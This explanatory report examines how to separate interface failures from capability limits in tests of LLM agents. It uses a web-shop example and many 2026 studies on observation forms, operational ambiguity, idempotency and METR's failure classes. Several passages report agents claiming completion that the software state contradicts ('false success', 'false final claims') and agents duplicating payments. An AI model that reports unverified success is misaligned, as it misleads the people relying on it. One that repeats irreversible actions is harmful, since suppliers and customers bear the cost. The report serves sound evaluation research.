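# Separating interface failures from capability limits in tests of LLM agents on tasks made for people

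## What a failed run can and cannot show

A large language model (LLM) takes in text, and often images, and produces text. An LLM agent joins such a model to software that carries out what the model writes, so it can book a flight, edit a spreadsheet or play a video game. Many tests of agents use human-facing tasks, set in websites, desktop programs and games designed for people. When an agent fails such a task, the score alone does not show whether the model lacked an ability the task requires (a capability limit) or the software between model and task hid, distorted or blocked something the model needed (an interface failure).

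Suppose a tester sets up a practice copy of a web shop and tells an agent to change the delivery address on a customer's account to 14 Mill Street. The agent opens the account page, types the new street into the address form, presses what it takes to be the Save button and reports that it has changed the address. A checking program then finds the old address still in the shop's database and records a fail.

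Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this kind of outcome a false success, in which the agent claims completion but the recorded state of the software contradicts the claim. The term does not imply a particular cause, and at least five causes would fit the web shop case.

### Five possible causes

The Save button may have been missing from the page description. Some agents see no picture of the page and work only from a text list of its elements. This list often comes from the accessibility tree, an outline that browsers build for screen readers (programs that read pages aloud to blind users). *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) calls this tree "an artefact of developer diligence", and *Building Browser Agents* (2025) reports that even well-known form builders leave buttons for date pickers and dropdown lists without labels. *Beyond Pixels* (2025)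 adds that a text snapshot cannot capture documents embedded from other sites or graphics drawn on a canvas, although a screenshot would show both. An agent with no Save button in its list might press Enter and assume that was enough.

A run can also fail because the click missed the button. An agent that works from screenshots gives the coordinates of a point on the image, and other software turns them into a mouse click. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent for which this conversion went wrong. The service that ran the model shrank each screenshot from 1,920 pixels wide to about 1,440, but the agent's software read the model's coordinates as positions on the full-size page. If the model correctly located a Save button 1,200 pixels from the left edge, it would give 900, and the click would land 300 pixels short. A model can also misjudge the position itself. In both cases, the record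 shows a sensible intention and a click in the wrong place.

A third possibility is that the save timed out without notice. Servers get overloaded, requests take too long, and the script behind a button sometimes never loads. *WAREX* (2025) adds faults like these to existing web tests, and its designers expect an agent to refresh the page as a person would. In the web shop the fault is easy to miss because the new address is still in the box where the agent typed it. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a close counterpart in typed commands. Many programs ask for confirmation before they act. If the agent's software has closed the program's input, no answer can arrive, and some programs then do nothing but still return the status code 0, which conventionally means success.

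The model may also have misunderstood the instruction. It may have changed the billing address, or the address on one open order instead of the account. Or it may have misread the page and believed that a confirmation had appeared. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) labels a wrong reading of the goal a "cognitive failure" and a wrong reading of the screen a "visual state misunderstanding". It reserves "grounding error" for cases where the model picks the right target but the click misses it.

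Finally, the address may have changed after all, and the checking program read an out-of-date copy of the record.

All five runs score zero. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to pass/fail scoring because it discards the actions and reasoning that produced the outcome, so a low score may come from a gap in capability or from a bottleneck in the software around the model. The agent's closing message doesn't identify the cause either, since it can read the same in all five cases.

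Repeating a run measures the pass rate more precisely but does not separate the model's errors from interface failures. Suppose, to simplify, that a run passes only if the model chooses correctly, with probability *p*, and the interface then carries out the choice, with probability *q*, and that the two are independent. The pass rate over many runs estimates the product *pq*. A rate of 40% fits a model that always chooses correctly behind an interface that works 40% of the time (*p* = 1, *q* = 0.4), the reverse (*p* = 0.4, *q* = 1), and any other pair whose product is 0.4.

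Even a pass rate of zero is ambiguous. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the cause is usually a broken task. A failed run shows only that this model, connected to this software, did not leave this copy of the shop in a state that this checking program accepts.

### The parts of an agent test

At each turn, the model receives one block of input and produces one block of output. The input has a maximum length, the context window, which engineers count in tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as the input tokens that a model can access while it generates the next one. If the agent read the customer's instructions forty steps ago and they no longer fit in the window, the model can't use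 them unless another program puts them back.

That other program is the harness. It calls the model in a loop, selects what goes into the context window, carries out the model's actions, manages memory between steps and determines when the run ends. It also enforces permissions and spending limits. Many writers call it a scaffold. Anthropic's guide distinguishes this "agent harness" from the "evaluation harness", which starts the tests, records them and adds up the grades. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the agent's harness as part of what a test measures, and warns that a restrictive one can artificially limit the model.

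The interface is the part of the harness that determines what the model receives and which actions it can take. The word can be confusing because the web shop also has an interface, built for customers. The shop's is a graphical user interface (GUI), with on-screen buttons, menus and forms that a person works with mouse and keyboard. In a command-line interface (CLI), the user types commands and reads text replies. An agent can reach either kind only through its harness. A customer who opens the address page sees a Save button, while the agent receives the page in whatever form the harness provides.

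The environment consists of the shop's pages, server and database, and the browser that displays the shop. It holds the state the agent is supposed to change, much of which is never shown on screen. Where the customer sees a street name, the database may hold a record number, a timestamp and a flag showing that a courier has confirmed the address.

The verifier is the program that checks whether the final state meets the task's goal. A good one checks more than the agent's message and the visible page. Anthropic's guide describes how WebArena, a test of agents on websites, confirms in the site's own records that an order exists, because a confirmation page alone is not enough proof. *LoWAgent* (2026), another web test, checks database records and the final page. When a task implies that nothing else should change, it also looks for unintended changes. Such a verifier would fail an agent that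 saved the new address but wiped the customer's phone number.

### One turn of the loop

A run consists of repeated turns of observation, decision and action. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each turn in symbols, which help to locate a failure. In a slightly simplified version, the environment is in a state *e* and exposes a raw signal *x*, such as the pixels on the screen or the code of the page. The harness converts *x* into an observation *o*, adds the goal and the history to make a context *c*, and sends *c* to the model. The model returns a proposal *y*. The harness turns *y* into an executed action *a*, which moves the environment to a new state *e′*.

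*e* → *x* → *o* → *c* → *y* → *a* → *e′*

Only the step from *c* to *y* happens inside the model. Misunderstanding an order and misjudging a position on the screen are both errors in that step. A button missing from the page description is lost between *x* and *o*. The faulty conversion that Han describes happens between *y* and *a*. The silent timeout happens after *a*, when the action is sent but the state doesn't change and the next observation doesn't show that anything went wrong. The verifier's mistake happens outside the chain.

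The symbols also distinguish a model's proposal from the executed action, a difference that a tester can easily forget when reading a record of the run. Han turns a similar division into a checklist for web agents: whether the harness interpreted the reply as intended, whether the action took effect, whether the model was shown the result, and whether its input included the information it needed.

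Harnesses differ most visibly in the form of the observation. For the Save button in the web shop, the usual forms might look like this:

| Form of observation | What the model receives | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | A picture with a rectangle marked "Save address" | Anything below the visible part of the page, or too small to read |
| Accessibility tree | An entry such as: 41, button, "Save address" | The name, if the developers supplied none; pictures and colours |
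| Plain text | The words "Save address" among the other words on the page | Which words are buttons, and where they stand |
| Internal state | The shop's own record, such as: address saved = no | The page itself, and the work of finding the fact on it |

Many harnesses combine several of these. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test on professional desktop software, offers screenshots, accessibility trees, and screenshots with a numbered mark over each element the agent can operate, along with the clipboard's contents and the titles of open windows. *SCUBA* (2025), built on Salesforce's business software, gives a browser agent a marked screenshot and a numbered list made from the page's code. The list opens with two links that most people looking at the page would never notice, "Skip to Navigation" and "Skip to Main Content". Internal state goes furthest beyond what a person sees, since it can contain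 facts that no customer could learn from the shop's pages.

Actions vary too. An agent that works from screenshots usually sends mouse and keyboard events, and each click needs a position. In one of the set-ups in *SCALECUA* (2026), the model outputs a point on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid and the harness rescales it to a screen of 1,280 by 800 pixels, so (700, 500) becomes a click at (896, 400). Turning the intention "press Save" into the right place or element on the screen is called grounding, and its difficulty depends on the interface. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test on administrative work in healthcare, all agents have the same set of actions. Those with the accessibility tree pick an element by its identifier, while those with only a screenshot must also work out where the element is.

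Typed commands don't need a screen position. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a software engineering test, lets agents either send a text command with a time limit or click, drag and press keys. The shortest route is a direct call to a program. If the shop's developers have written a function that changes an address, the agent only has to supply the customer's number and the new street, without using the page with the Save button. Passing this way shows that the agent understood the order, but not whether it could have operated the form.

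### Three reasons for testing

How much an interface failure matters depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator judging whether a model is dangerous worries most about underestimating it. Suppose the task had been to take over the customer's account, and the model planned the theft correctly but a conversion error made every click miss. The score would make the model look harmless, yet a criminal with the same model could fix the conversion. Evaluators therefore practise elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until a test brings out what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a body of nine countries and the European Union, warns that without effective elicitation a test may miss capabilities that a model does not display under default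 settings. It also warns against the opposite error, tuning the set-up so closely to the test that the score overstates what the model can do.

The European Union's Code of Practice for AI asks the companies that sign it to use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities and that match what potential misusers could do. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists changes to scaffolding and tools among the Code's examples of such methods.

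*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists procurement among the decisions that test reports inform. For a buyer, the score of the whole system is the right one to look at, provided the test used the harness and the kind of website that the buyer will use. A shop owner who buys an agent to change delivery addresses gets the model and its harness together, and if the address stays unchanged, the parcel goes to the wrong house whichever of them was at fault. The cause still matters afterwards, because a supplier can fix a coordinate conversion error without waiting for a new model, whereas a model that keeps confusing billing and delivery addresses may need replacing.

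A score alone is not enough to support a claim about the model, such as that it can or cannot plan a task of twenty steps, because the score depends on both the model and the harness. Under the International Network's guidance, evaluators should define in advance what they mean to measure, and measure its components separately or at least keep them from distorting the result. A missed click on a Save button distorts a study of planning, but it may be what a study of how well models operate screens is meant to count, if the error was the model's own.

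Kirgis and colleagues make a similar point about limits on how much text an agent may process. A limit tight enough to cut the agent off makes the score a poor measure of a general capacity for cyberattacks. If the test is explicitly about one model with one scaffold and one limit, the score is still a valid measurement of that setup, but it may not predict anything about use under a different limit.

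## When the interface makes success impossible

If two situations call for different actions but look identical through the interface, no model, however capable, can be sure of acting correctly in both. This is the strictest notion of an interface failure, and it is older than language models. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, calls the problem "perceptual aliasing" and gives the example of an agent that leaves an office to find a printer and ends up in one of two places. The agent perceives both as "hall", but it needs to act differently in each to reach the printer.

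### A payment with no confirmation

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, applies the idea to software tools and considers an operation that takes effect even though its reply never arrives. Suppose the web shop's agent has to pay a supplier's £200 invoice. It sends the payment and gets back only a timeout message.

Two histories fit that message. In *h*₁ the payment went through and the confirmation got lost on the way back. In *h*₂ the request never reached the bank, and no money moved. Wang's observation function, Γ, takes a history and returns what the interface shows the model. Here it returns the same timeout message for both:

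Γ(*h*₁) = Γ(*h*₂)

Each history also has a set of safe actions, *A*(*h*), which are the next steps that respect the task's rules and do no harm. After *h*₁ the agent must not pay again, or the supplier gets £400. After *h*₂ it must pay again, or the invoice stays open. The two sets have no member in common:

*A*(*h*₁) ∩ *A*(*h*₂) = ∅

Wang calls this combination operational ambiguity. A model can base its choice only on what it receives, so it chooses in the same way after both histories. It may guess which history is more likely, but it cannot guarantee the right action in both cases.

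Comparing histories in pairs can miss some cases where the interface makes success impossible. Suppose three histories look alike, and their safe actions are {*a*, *b*}, {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *c*}. Every pair shares a safe action, but no action is safe in all three. Heng (2026) proves more generally in *Global Coherence* that a rule that always picks a valid action exists exactly when, for every observation, all the situations that could produce it share at least one valid action.

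Heng also derives a limit on how often guessing can succeed. If *k* situations look the same to a model and no action is valid in more than one of them, the model's probabilities of success in each add up to at most 1. Its probability of success in the worst of them is therefore at most 1/*k*. A model can reach that limit by taking one valid action from each situation and choosing among them with equal probability.

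Heng gave a frontier model a log in which three teams changed, reverted and re-applied one shared setting, and asked it which version was now in force. The model solved all 40 tasks when the log included the last event. With that event hidden, three different histories produced the same log. Longer reasoning, majority votes and reviewer roles then gave between 12 and 17 correct answers out of 40, none significantly above the one-in-three chance rate. Adding one sentence stating the missing event restored the score to 40 out of 40, which shows that the model had lacked information, not ability.

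Wang describes two remedies. The interface can provide evidence that distinguishes the histories, such as a payment status the agent can look up. Or it can make one action safe in both. Many payment services do this with an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. The agent can then resend the payment under the same key without knowing which history it is in.

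Protection against counting a retry twice is easy to leave out. In one draft standard that *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines, the server adds a payment to the amount spent before it responds to the agent. If the response gets lost and the agent retries without a lasting key, the server can count the same payment twice.

### When the needed action is missing

An agent can know what to do and still fail because the interface offers no way to do it. If *B* is the set of actions that the interface can carry out, success also requires that *A*(*h*) and *B* overlap. For example, an agent may know that the new address is unsaved and that the Save button is below the visible part of the page, but it can't save the address if its harness has no scroll action and no other way to reach the button. Command-line versions of tests can have the same problem when they lack a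 command that the task needs.

If the interface lacks a required action, the pass rate stays at zero unless there is another way to complete the task. If it hides a distinction the model needs, the model can still pass some of the time, depending on how often each situation occurs. For example, if 95 of every 100 timeouts hide a completed payment, a model that never retries a payment after a timeout is right 95% of the time. A high score therefore doesn't rule out a hidden distinction.

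### Callable and operable tools

Wang calls a tool callable if an agent can find the operation, send a correctly formed request and receive a valid response. The tool is operable to the extent that its interface also lets the agent continue safely when something goes wrong, for instance by reporting a job's progress or making retries harmless. The payment tool that returns only a timeout is callable but barely operable.

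To measure the difference, Wang built AFT-Bench, a set of simulated jobs with injected faults. Each comparison changes only the interface and keeps the task, the software behind it, the starting state, the fault, the control program, the model and the execution budget the same. The stronger interface is allowed to reveal more about a job or protect it better, but it must not add a business function or do the task for the agent.

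Wang first ran the comparisons with a scripted controller and then froze the tasks, faults and scoring. Wang next tested Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on six groups of tasks, which produced 2,385 result rows in total. The table gives the main effects, pooled over the three models.

| Injected fault | What the stronger interface adds | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| An interruption that leaves the job itself intact | A way to resume the same job | Recovery up 100 |
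| Loss of the running program's working state | A lasting record of the job | Recovery up 100 |
| A reply lost after the action took effect | Protection against repeats | Duplicate actions down 56.9 |
| Data or permissions that change before the agent acts | Checks at the moment of the change | Unsafe commits down 50.0 |
| A reply that misreports the outcome | A check of the real state | False final claims down 27.8 |

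An unsafe commit is a change that goes through even though the agent used outdated data or no longer had permission. The false final claims include reporting success when the job failed and reporting failure when it succeeded.

The two 100-point effects are largely due to the study's design. Wang chose each fault to match the remedy being tested, so the recovery trials involved interrupting a job and comparing an interface that could resume it with one that could not. All 72 matched pairs had the same result, which confirms that none of the three models found a way around the missing function. The result doesn't show how often agents meet such interruptions in ordinary use, and Wang doesn't claim that it does.

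The smaller effects are more informative about the models. Checking the real state cut false claims by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported outcomes more cautiously. This fits the criterion, because for this fault the weaker interface made a true report harder but not impossible. When a reply might be wrong, a careful model can still say "I could not confirm this", which is honest whatever happened.

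The figure for duplicates has a different weakness. It counts only repeated actions, so a model that never retried would get a perfect result while leaving every payment that really failed unpaid. A direct test of operational ambiguity needs both cases where the payment failed and cases where it went through.

### Defects in working software

Wang's faults are artificial, but similar ones occur in software that people use. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 40 open-source projects in which a model operates websites, desktop programs or phones. They looked for failures in the code that takes screenshots, carries out clicks and reports results. From about 2,000 issue reports, they confirmed 99 defects by examining fixes or reproducing the fault. For each defect, they then checked the other 39 projects for the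 same mistake, and the further failures they could reproduce brought the total to 335. They sorted these into 11 defect patterns and published them as a library called MALVA.

A user asked UI-TARS-desktop, an agent that works from screenshots, to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent typed the message and clicked the send button, but its own small, transparent status window covered the button and blocked the click, so the message was never sent. The model's input did not show whether the button was covered, even though a covered button required a different action.

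In another project, *computer_use_ootb*, taking a screenshot closed an open dropdown menu before the agent could choose an option. The agent opened the menu, took a screenshot, found the menu closed and opened it again, indefinitely. A third agent, Clevrr-Computer, used a function that always reported a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, whatever the real size of the display. A model can't tell the screen's real size from that report alone, though the right place to click may depend on it.

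Of the 40 projects, 90% had more than one type of defect. In 119 of the 335 failures, the agent did the wrong thing but the software never stopped with an error. These numbers show how widespread the defects are across projects. They don't measure the share of an agent's failed runs caused by the interface, because Shao and colleagues searched for known defects and did not sample runs at random.

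Not every entry in the library is an interface failure in this report's sense. In one, a phone agent tried to tap element 70 on a screen with only 66 elements. Shao and colleagues class this as a defect because the software should have checked that the target existed. But the model chose the nonexistent target, and a check that caught this error would not have shown that the model could do the task.

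Some of these defects can be found before any model runs. Shao and colleagues wrote a program that searches an agent's source code for missing checks. On 20 further projects, it found 86 of 112 known defects and raised 64 false alarms. It missed every case where a website blocked the agent, because those arise only when the agent is running.

### Sites that block bots

Many websites try to keep automated visitors out, often with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Whether a block makes success impossible depends on what the task permits. *AgentHeal* (2026), a test of how web agents cope with barriers, keeps the main site unavailable for the whole run. The agent is supposed to look for copies in mirrors, caches or archives, so it can still reach the goal.

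*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), a revised test of agents on live websites, specifies the site for each task and fails any agent that completes the task elsewhere. An agent blocked from that site cannot pass, so the test lets a person solve CAPTCHAs there and allows a new attempt when the cause of a failure is clearly outside the agent. It allows none for bugs in the agent's own software. That rule suits a score for the whole system, but it would count a coordinate conversion error in that software against the model.

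Earlier reports on the original WebVoyager test were less consistent. Akkil and colleagues found that the developers of Wilbur and Agent-E counted CAPTCHAs as failures, while most other reports did not specify how CAPTCHAs were counted. The effect on a score can be large. Han sorted 100 tasks on live sites by their best outcome over many runs. Sixteen involved sites that were unreachable from the test network, and only about four were attributed to gaps in the agent's capability. The categories are approximate and overlap slightly, but any agent on that network would have failed those 16 tasks.

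A run can also be blocked because the agent refuses to act. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that an agent running Anthropic's Claude in the Chrome browser declined to solve one kind of CAPTCHA in 20 attempts. Some Claude-based agents cited safety guidelines against bypassing such checks. These runs don't show that the interface lacked the necessary action or that the model was unable to perform it.

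### States that one more action would reveal

A possible task and an impossible one may look identical until the agent takes another step. SeeAct, another agent in the study by Shao and colleagues, was looking for a table column that came into view only after scrolling sideways. It repeatedly concluded that nothing matched, and gave up. The first screenshot alone doesn't prove the task was impossible, because SeeAct could have reached the column if its harness allowed sideways scrolling.

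A strict definition of when the interface makes success impossible must cover everything the agent is allowed to look up. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) treats two worlds as equivalent only if every permitted read returns results with the same distribution in both, whatever has happened so far. If a permitted read would distinguish the two worlds, the agent is at fault for not making it.

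*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports 25,930 runs in six simulated services, including billing, email and customer support. The experiment included matched worlds that differed only in whether a request had taken effect before it timed out. When agents could look up the record to check, frontier models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs, and two weaker models did so in 18%. Since the interface was the same, the difference comes from the models.

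But when the original request was still on its way, the frontier models produced duplicate payments in 56% of runs. The agent checked, found no payment and sent another, and then the first one arrived. Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this. Suppose a model always completes the payment within a time *T* if the first request has failed, which means it must send the payment again before *T*. If the first request is slow and takes effect only after *T*, every check before then gives the same result as if it had failed. The model therefore also sends the payment again when the request is slow, and the supplier receives it twice.

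Waiting helps only if the agent knows how long a request can take. When the delay was always 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking completed the payment, email or other action exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait achieved this in only 84% of runs. When the interface offered idempotency keys for every action that needed one, duplicates from slow requests fell from 61% to 9% in the four models tested, with no change to the models.

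Frontier models produced fewer duplicates when they had no way of checking (13%) than when they had a reliable record to consult (28%). Without a record, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew what had happened, whereas models with a record relied on a check that could not detect a request still under way. Asking for help is safe in both histories, so whether the intersection is empty, and success therefore impossible, depends on whether the task lets the agent ask and whether anyone answers.

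### Lucky guesses

An agent may also guess correctly. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) separates luck from justified action by replaying a single decision in every hidden state that fits what the model saw. After a timeout, the original request may have failed, still be running, or have finished without yet showing up in the record.

In one condition, GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions, each replayed in three states, which gave 120 outcomes. In 41 of those outcomes, the agent finished the job with exactly one effect. Thirty came from retries with the original, valid key. The other 11 came from retries with a wrong key, which worked only in the state where the first request had failed. In the other two states, the same retries would have produced duplicates.

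A claim that the interface hides something essential is about what a model can guarantee, so a single pass doesn't refute it. A bad guess doesn't establish it either. In this test the valid key was visible, so the unsupported retries were the model's own errors, even the ones that happened to work.

### The limit of the strict definition

To call a task impossible in this sense, a tester must name either the missing action or a set of situations that look the same to the agent but have no safe action in common. People often use the word more loosely. Akkil and colleagues report that the developers of one agent, Browser Use, removed 55 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks as "impossible", although many were only difficult. The agent scored 89% on the remaining 588. If all 55 had been kept and counted as failures, the score would have been about 81%.

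Most disputed interfaces leave the model some clue or alternative route. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* measures partial clues by the distance between the records an agent would see in two worlds. The distance is 0 if the records have the same distribution and 1 if they never coincide. A model's probability of acting before it asks its first question can differ between the worlds by at most this distance. No model can tell the worlds apart when the distance is 0, but a better model may make better use of the evidence when it is higher.

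The web shop's unlabelled Save button is one of these less clear cases. If the page description lists an unlabelled button below the address form, a model can press it, reload the page and check whether the new address is still there.

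## When the interface only makes success harder

An agent can still finish the job with the unlabelled Save button, but it has to do extra work that has little to do with understanding the customer's order. A model could get that work wrong and still manage the change on a page with proper labels. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. In their studies, children and animals often fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure.

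### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. Native English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" or lose track of sentences with several nested clauses. They know the rules but make these mistakes because their attention and working memory are limited. When the same people can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, it is because they don't know the language.

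Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks researchers to draw this distinction when machines fail, and borrows two cases from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but clumsy hands would explain that too. When researchers showed babies objects that floated without support, the babies stared at them longer than at supported objects, apparently because they had expected a fall. The other case involves chimpanzees, which don't learn to speak even when raised around English speakers, perhaps because they can't form the sounds. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made a real lack of ability more likely.

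To compare machines with people, Firestone recommends giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or fitting the task to each. One example closely resembles the case of an agent with too few actions. Image classifiers that had to pick from a fixed list of labels, with no option for "none of these", confidently labelled certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". This looked like a bizarre mistake, but when Zhou and Firestone showed people the same patterns with a similar list, people's choices agreed with the machines' more often than chance would predict.

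Machines can still do worse than people under fairer test conditions. Nine image classifiers of that period were at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best classifier had learned almost nothing from a million. Because the pictures were simple and people and classifiers chose between the same two answers, Firestone concludes that the gap probably reflects a difference in underlying ability.

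Chomsky's definition depends on knowledge, which not everyone will grant to a language model. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) avoid the word. They start from a standard of success on a task and define competence as the "computational capacity to meet that normative standard under ideal conditions". They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of concluding from every failure that the capacity is missing. This mistake ignores task demands and limits on computation. For example, a model that fails when it must answer at once may solve the same problem when it can write out more intermediate steps. An interface can both add task demands and limit computation. Millière and Rathkopf also describe failures that no interface can prevent, in which one process inside the network interferes with another that would have given the right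 answer.

They count a demand as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. People can disagree about whether a demand is independent. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test with a shuffled alphabet, saw the models' scores drop, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that a shuffled alphabet forces a model to count letter positions, which models did poorly unless they could run code. Both sides accept the drop in scores but disagree about whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy, and more scores of the same kind would not settle that.

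### Measuring the effect of task demands

Hu and Levy showed in 2023 that a language model's score on grammar depends on how the tester asks. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether demanding methods lower the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones, as they do for young children compared with older ones. They used 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

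Hu and Frank measured each of four abilities in a more and a less demanding way. Two were forms of reasoning: completing patterns in grids of digits, and solving puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, not $3. In the more demanding version, the model had to write the answer. In the less demanding one, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to a few given answers.

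The other two abilities concerned language. To test word prediction, they either directly read the probability of a passage's correct last word, or first asked the model what word was likely to come next. To test grammar, they either compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect sentence, or asked the model which was more correct.

For the three abilities scored as right or wrong, they measured the gap between methods in log odds. If a model is right with probability *p* under the easier method and *q* under the demanding one, the gap is

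ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))

A small model that scores 80% and 50% would have a gap of about 1.4, and a large model that scores 95% and 90% would have a gap of about 0.7. For word prediction, the gap was the difference in the logarithm of the correct word's probability.

The gap shrank significantly as models got larger for digit patterns, grammar and word prediction. The puzzles showed the same trend, but it was not statistically significant. In the Pythia family of models, the gap hardly changed with size in several of the tests. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten stages of its training. Early on, the model did well on digit patterns and word prediction when tested with the easier methods, but still did poorly with the demanding ones.

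The two reasoning tests are weaker evidence of hidden ability because a model that knows nothing will sometimes pick the right answer from a short list but will hardly ever write it unaided. Part of the gap in weak models could therefore come from guessing. The grammar and word prediction tests avoid this problem. Both methods offer two options in the grammar test, and both score the probability of the same word in the word prediction test. These tests are therefore better evidence that a demanding question can hide something a small model has learned.

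None of the 13 models operated a screen, and all are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about today's agents. If the pattern carries over, though, a difficult interface lowers every score and also exaggerates the difference between small and large models. A tester who ranks models through that interface will partly be ranking how well they cope with it.

Related evidence comes from n-back, a memory test in which a person sees a series of items and reports whether the current one matches the one *n* places earlier. One study had concluded from GPT-3.5's poor results at two and three places that the model had a limited working memory. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found that weak models' errors fitted a task with the wrong number of places, even after detailed instructions and demonstrations. The best model it tested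 was still about 85% accurate at ten places. This weakens the inference from a low score to a lack of memory, although it does not repeat Hu and Frank's experiment. The weak models still got the instructions wrong, which would be a serious fault in an agent.

### METR's three classes of failure

Evaluators of a real agent usually can't observe probabilities directly and must decide how to treat each failed run. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines for this in March 2024, aiming for a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work on it. Evaluators first improve the agent on a set of practice tasks, then run the final test and sort the failures as follows.

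| Class | What puts a failure in it | Examples | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix removes it and works on nearly all tasks | The agent's code cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; it submits unchecked work with plenty of budget left | Fix and rerun, repair and continue, or count as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix exists, and more effort may not help | Wrong reasoning about a tricky technical concept; trouble using information from earlier in the input | Leave as a failure, after an honest attempt to fix it on the practice tasks |
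| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but may not suit others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget; the browsing tool misreads some websites | Either fix as if spurious, or improve on the practice tasks and leave the rest as failures |

METR classes failures as real or spurious by how easily someone could repair them, whatever their source, so the classes do not correspond to the distinction between interface failures and capability limits. A refusal is spurious even if the interface worked. A failure can be "real" because the agent needed a tool that would take a lot of labour to build, although the same model might have passed with that tool. METR also counts a failure as a bug in the task, and therefore spurious, if a service blocked the agent for behaving like a bot or if people who tried the task relied on information that the agent never received.

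METR's treatment of the browsing tool is less obvious. The tool fails to show part of a particular page that the agent needs to do the task. This clearly fits the definition of an interface failure, and METR concedes that it looks like a bug. But METR still calls it a tradeoff if fixing it would require extra code for that one page.

The reason is overfitting, which means adjusting a system so closely to a test that it improves only on that test. Suppose the harness leaves out the web shop's Save button because the shop built its form in an unusual way. An evaluator can add a rule for this form in ten minutes, and the agent will pass. The agent will fail again on the next shop with a different unusual form, unless someone adds another rule. If evaluators repaired every such page during the final test, the score would describe an agent with a perfect browsing tool that no agent has in practice.

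METR therefore lets evaluators choose whether to make the repair, as long as they decide while still working on the practice tasks. The same run can then correctly count as a success in one evaluation and a failure in another, because an evaluation with the repair measures what the model does once it can see the page, while one without it measures how well the model and this browsing tool together handle unfamiliar websites.

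METR warned that it had not run a full evaluation with this method or confirmed by experiment that the classes were natural groups. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and its page for the guidelines still labels them version 0.1. METR also notes that evaluators who wrongly treat failures as spurious will overestimate a model, and that other misclassifications can lead them to underestimate it.

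In a later evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR described failures as "genuine" or "spurious". Its main measure was the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the agent succeeds at it half the time. Staff read many failed runs and identified seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent did not have. Leaving these out raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, which is a small change compared with the margin of error of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimate for the earlier GPT-5 also rose by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

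METR called this procedure "highly biased" because its staff had looked only at failures. Someone who reads only failed runs will find reasons to raise a score but not to lower it. A run that passed because of a lucky guess or a lenient verifier still counts as a success.

### The argument from an easier interface

Suppose a model fails to change the delivery address when it works from screenshots, then succeeds when the harness gives it a text list with a labelled Save button. It is tempting to conclude that the model had the ability all along. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

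1. The model failed the task through the harder interface.
2. The same model, unchanged, passed it through the easier one.
3. The pass did not come from luck, or from an answer the model had memorised or found.
4. The easier interface did none of the work that the test was meant to measure.
5. Nothing else that the harder interface required belongs to the ability in question.

If all five hold, the model had the ability at the time it failed.

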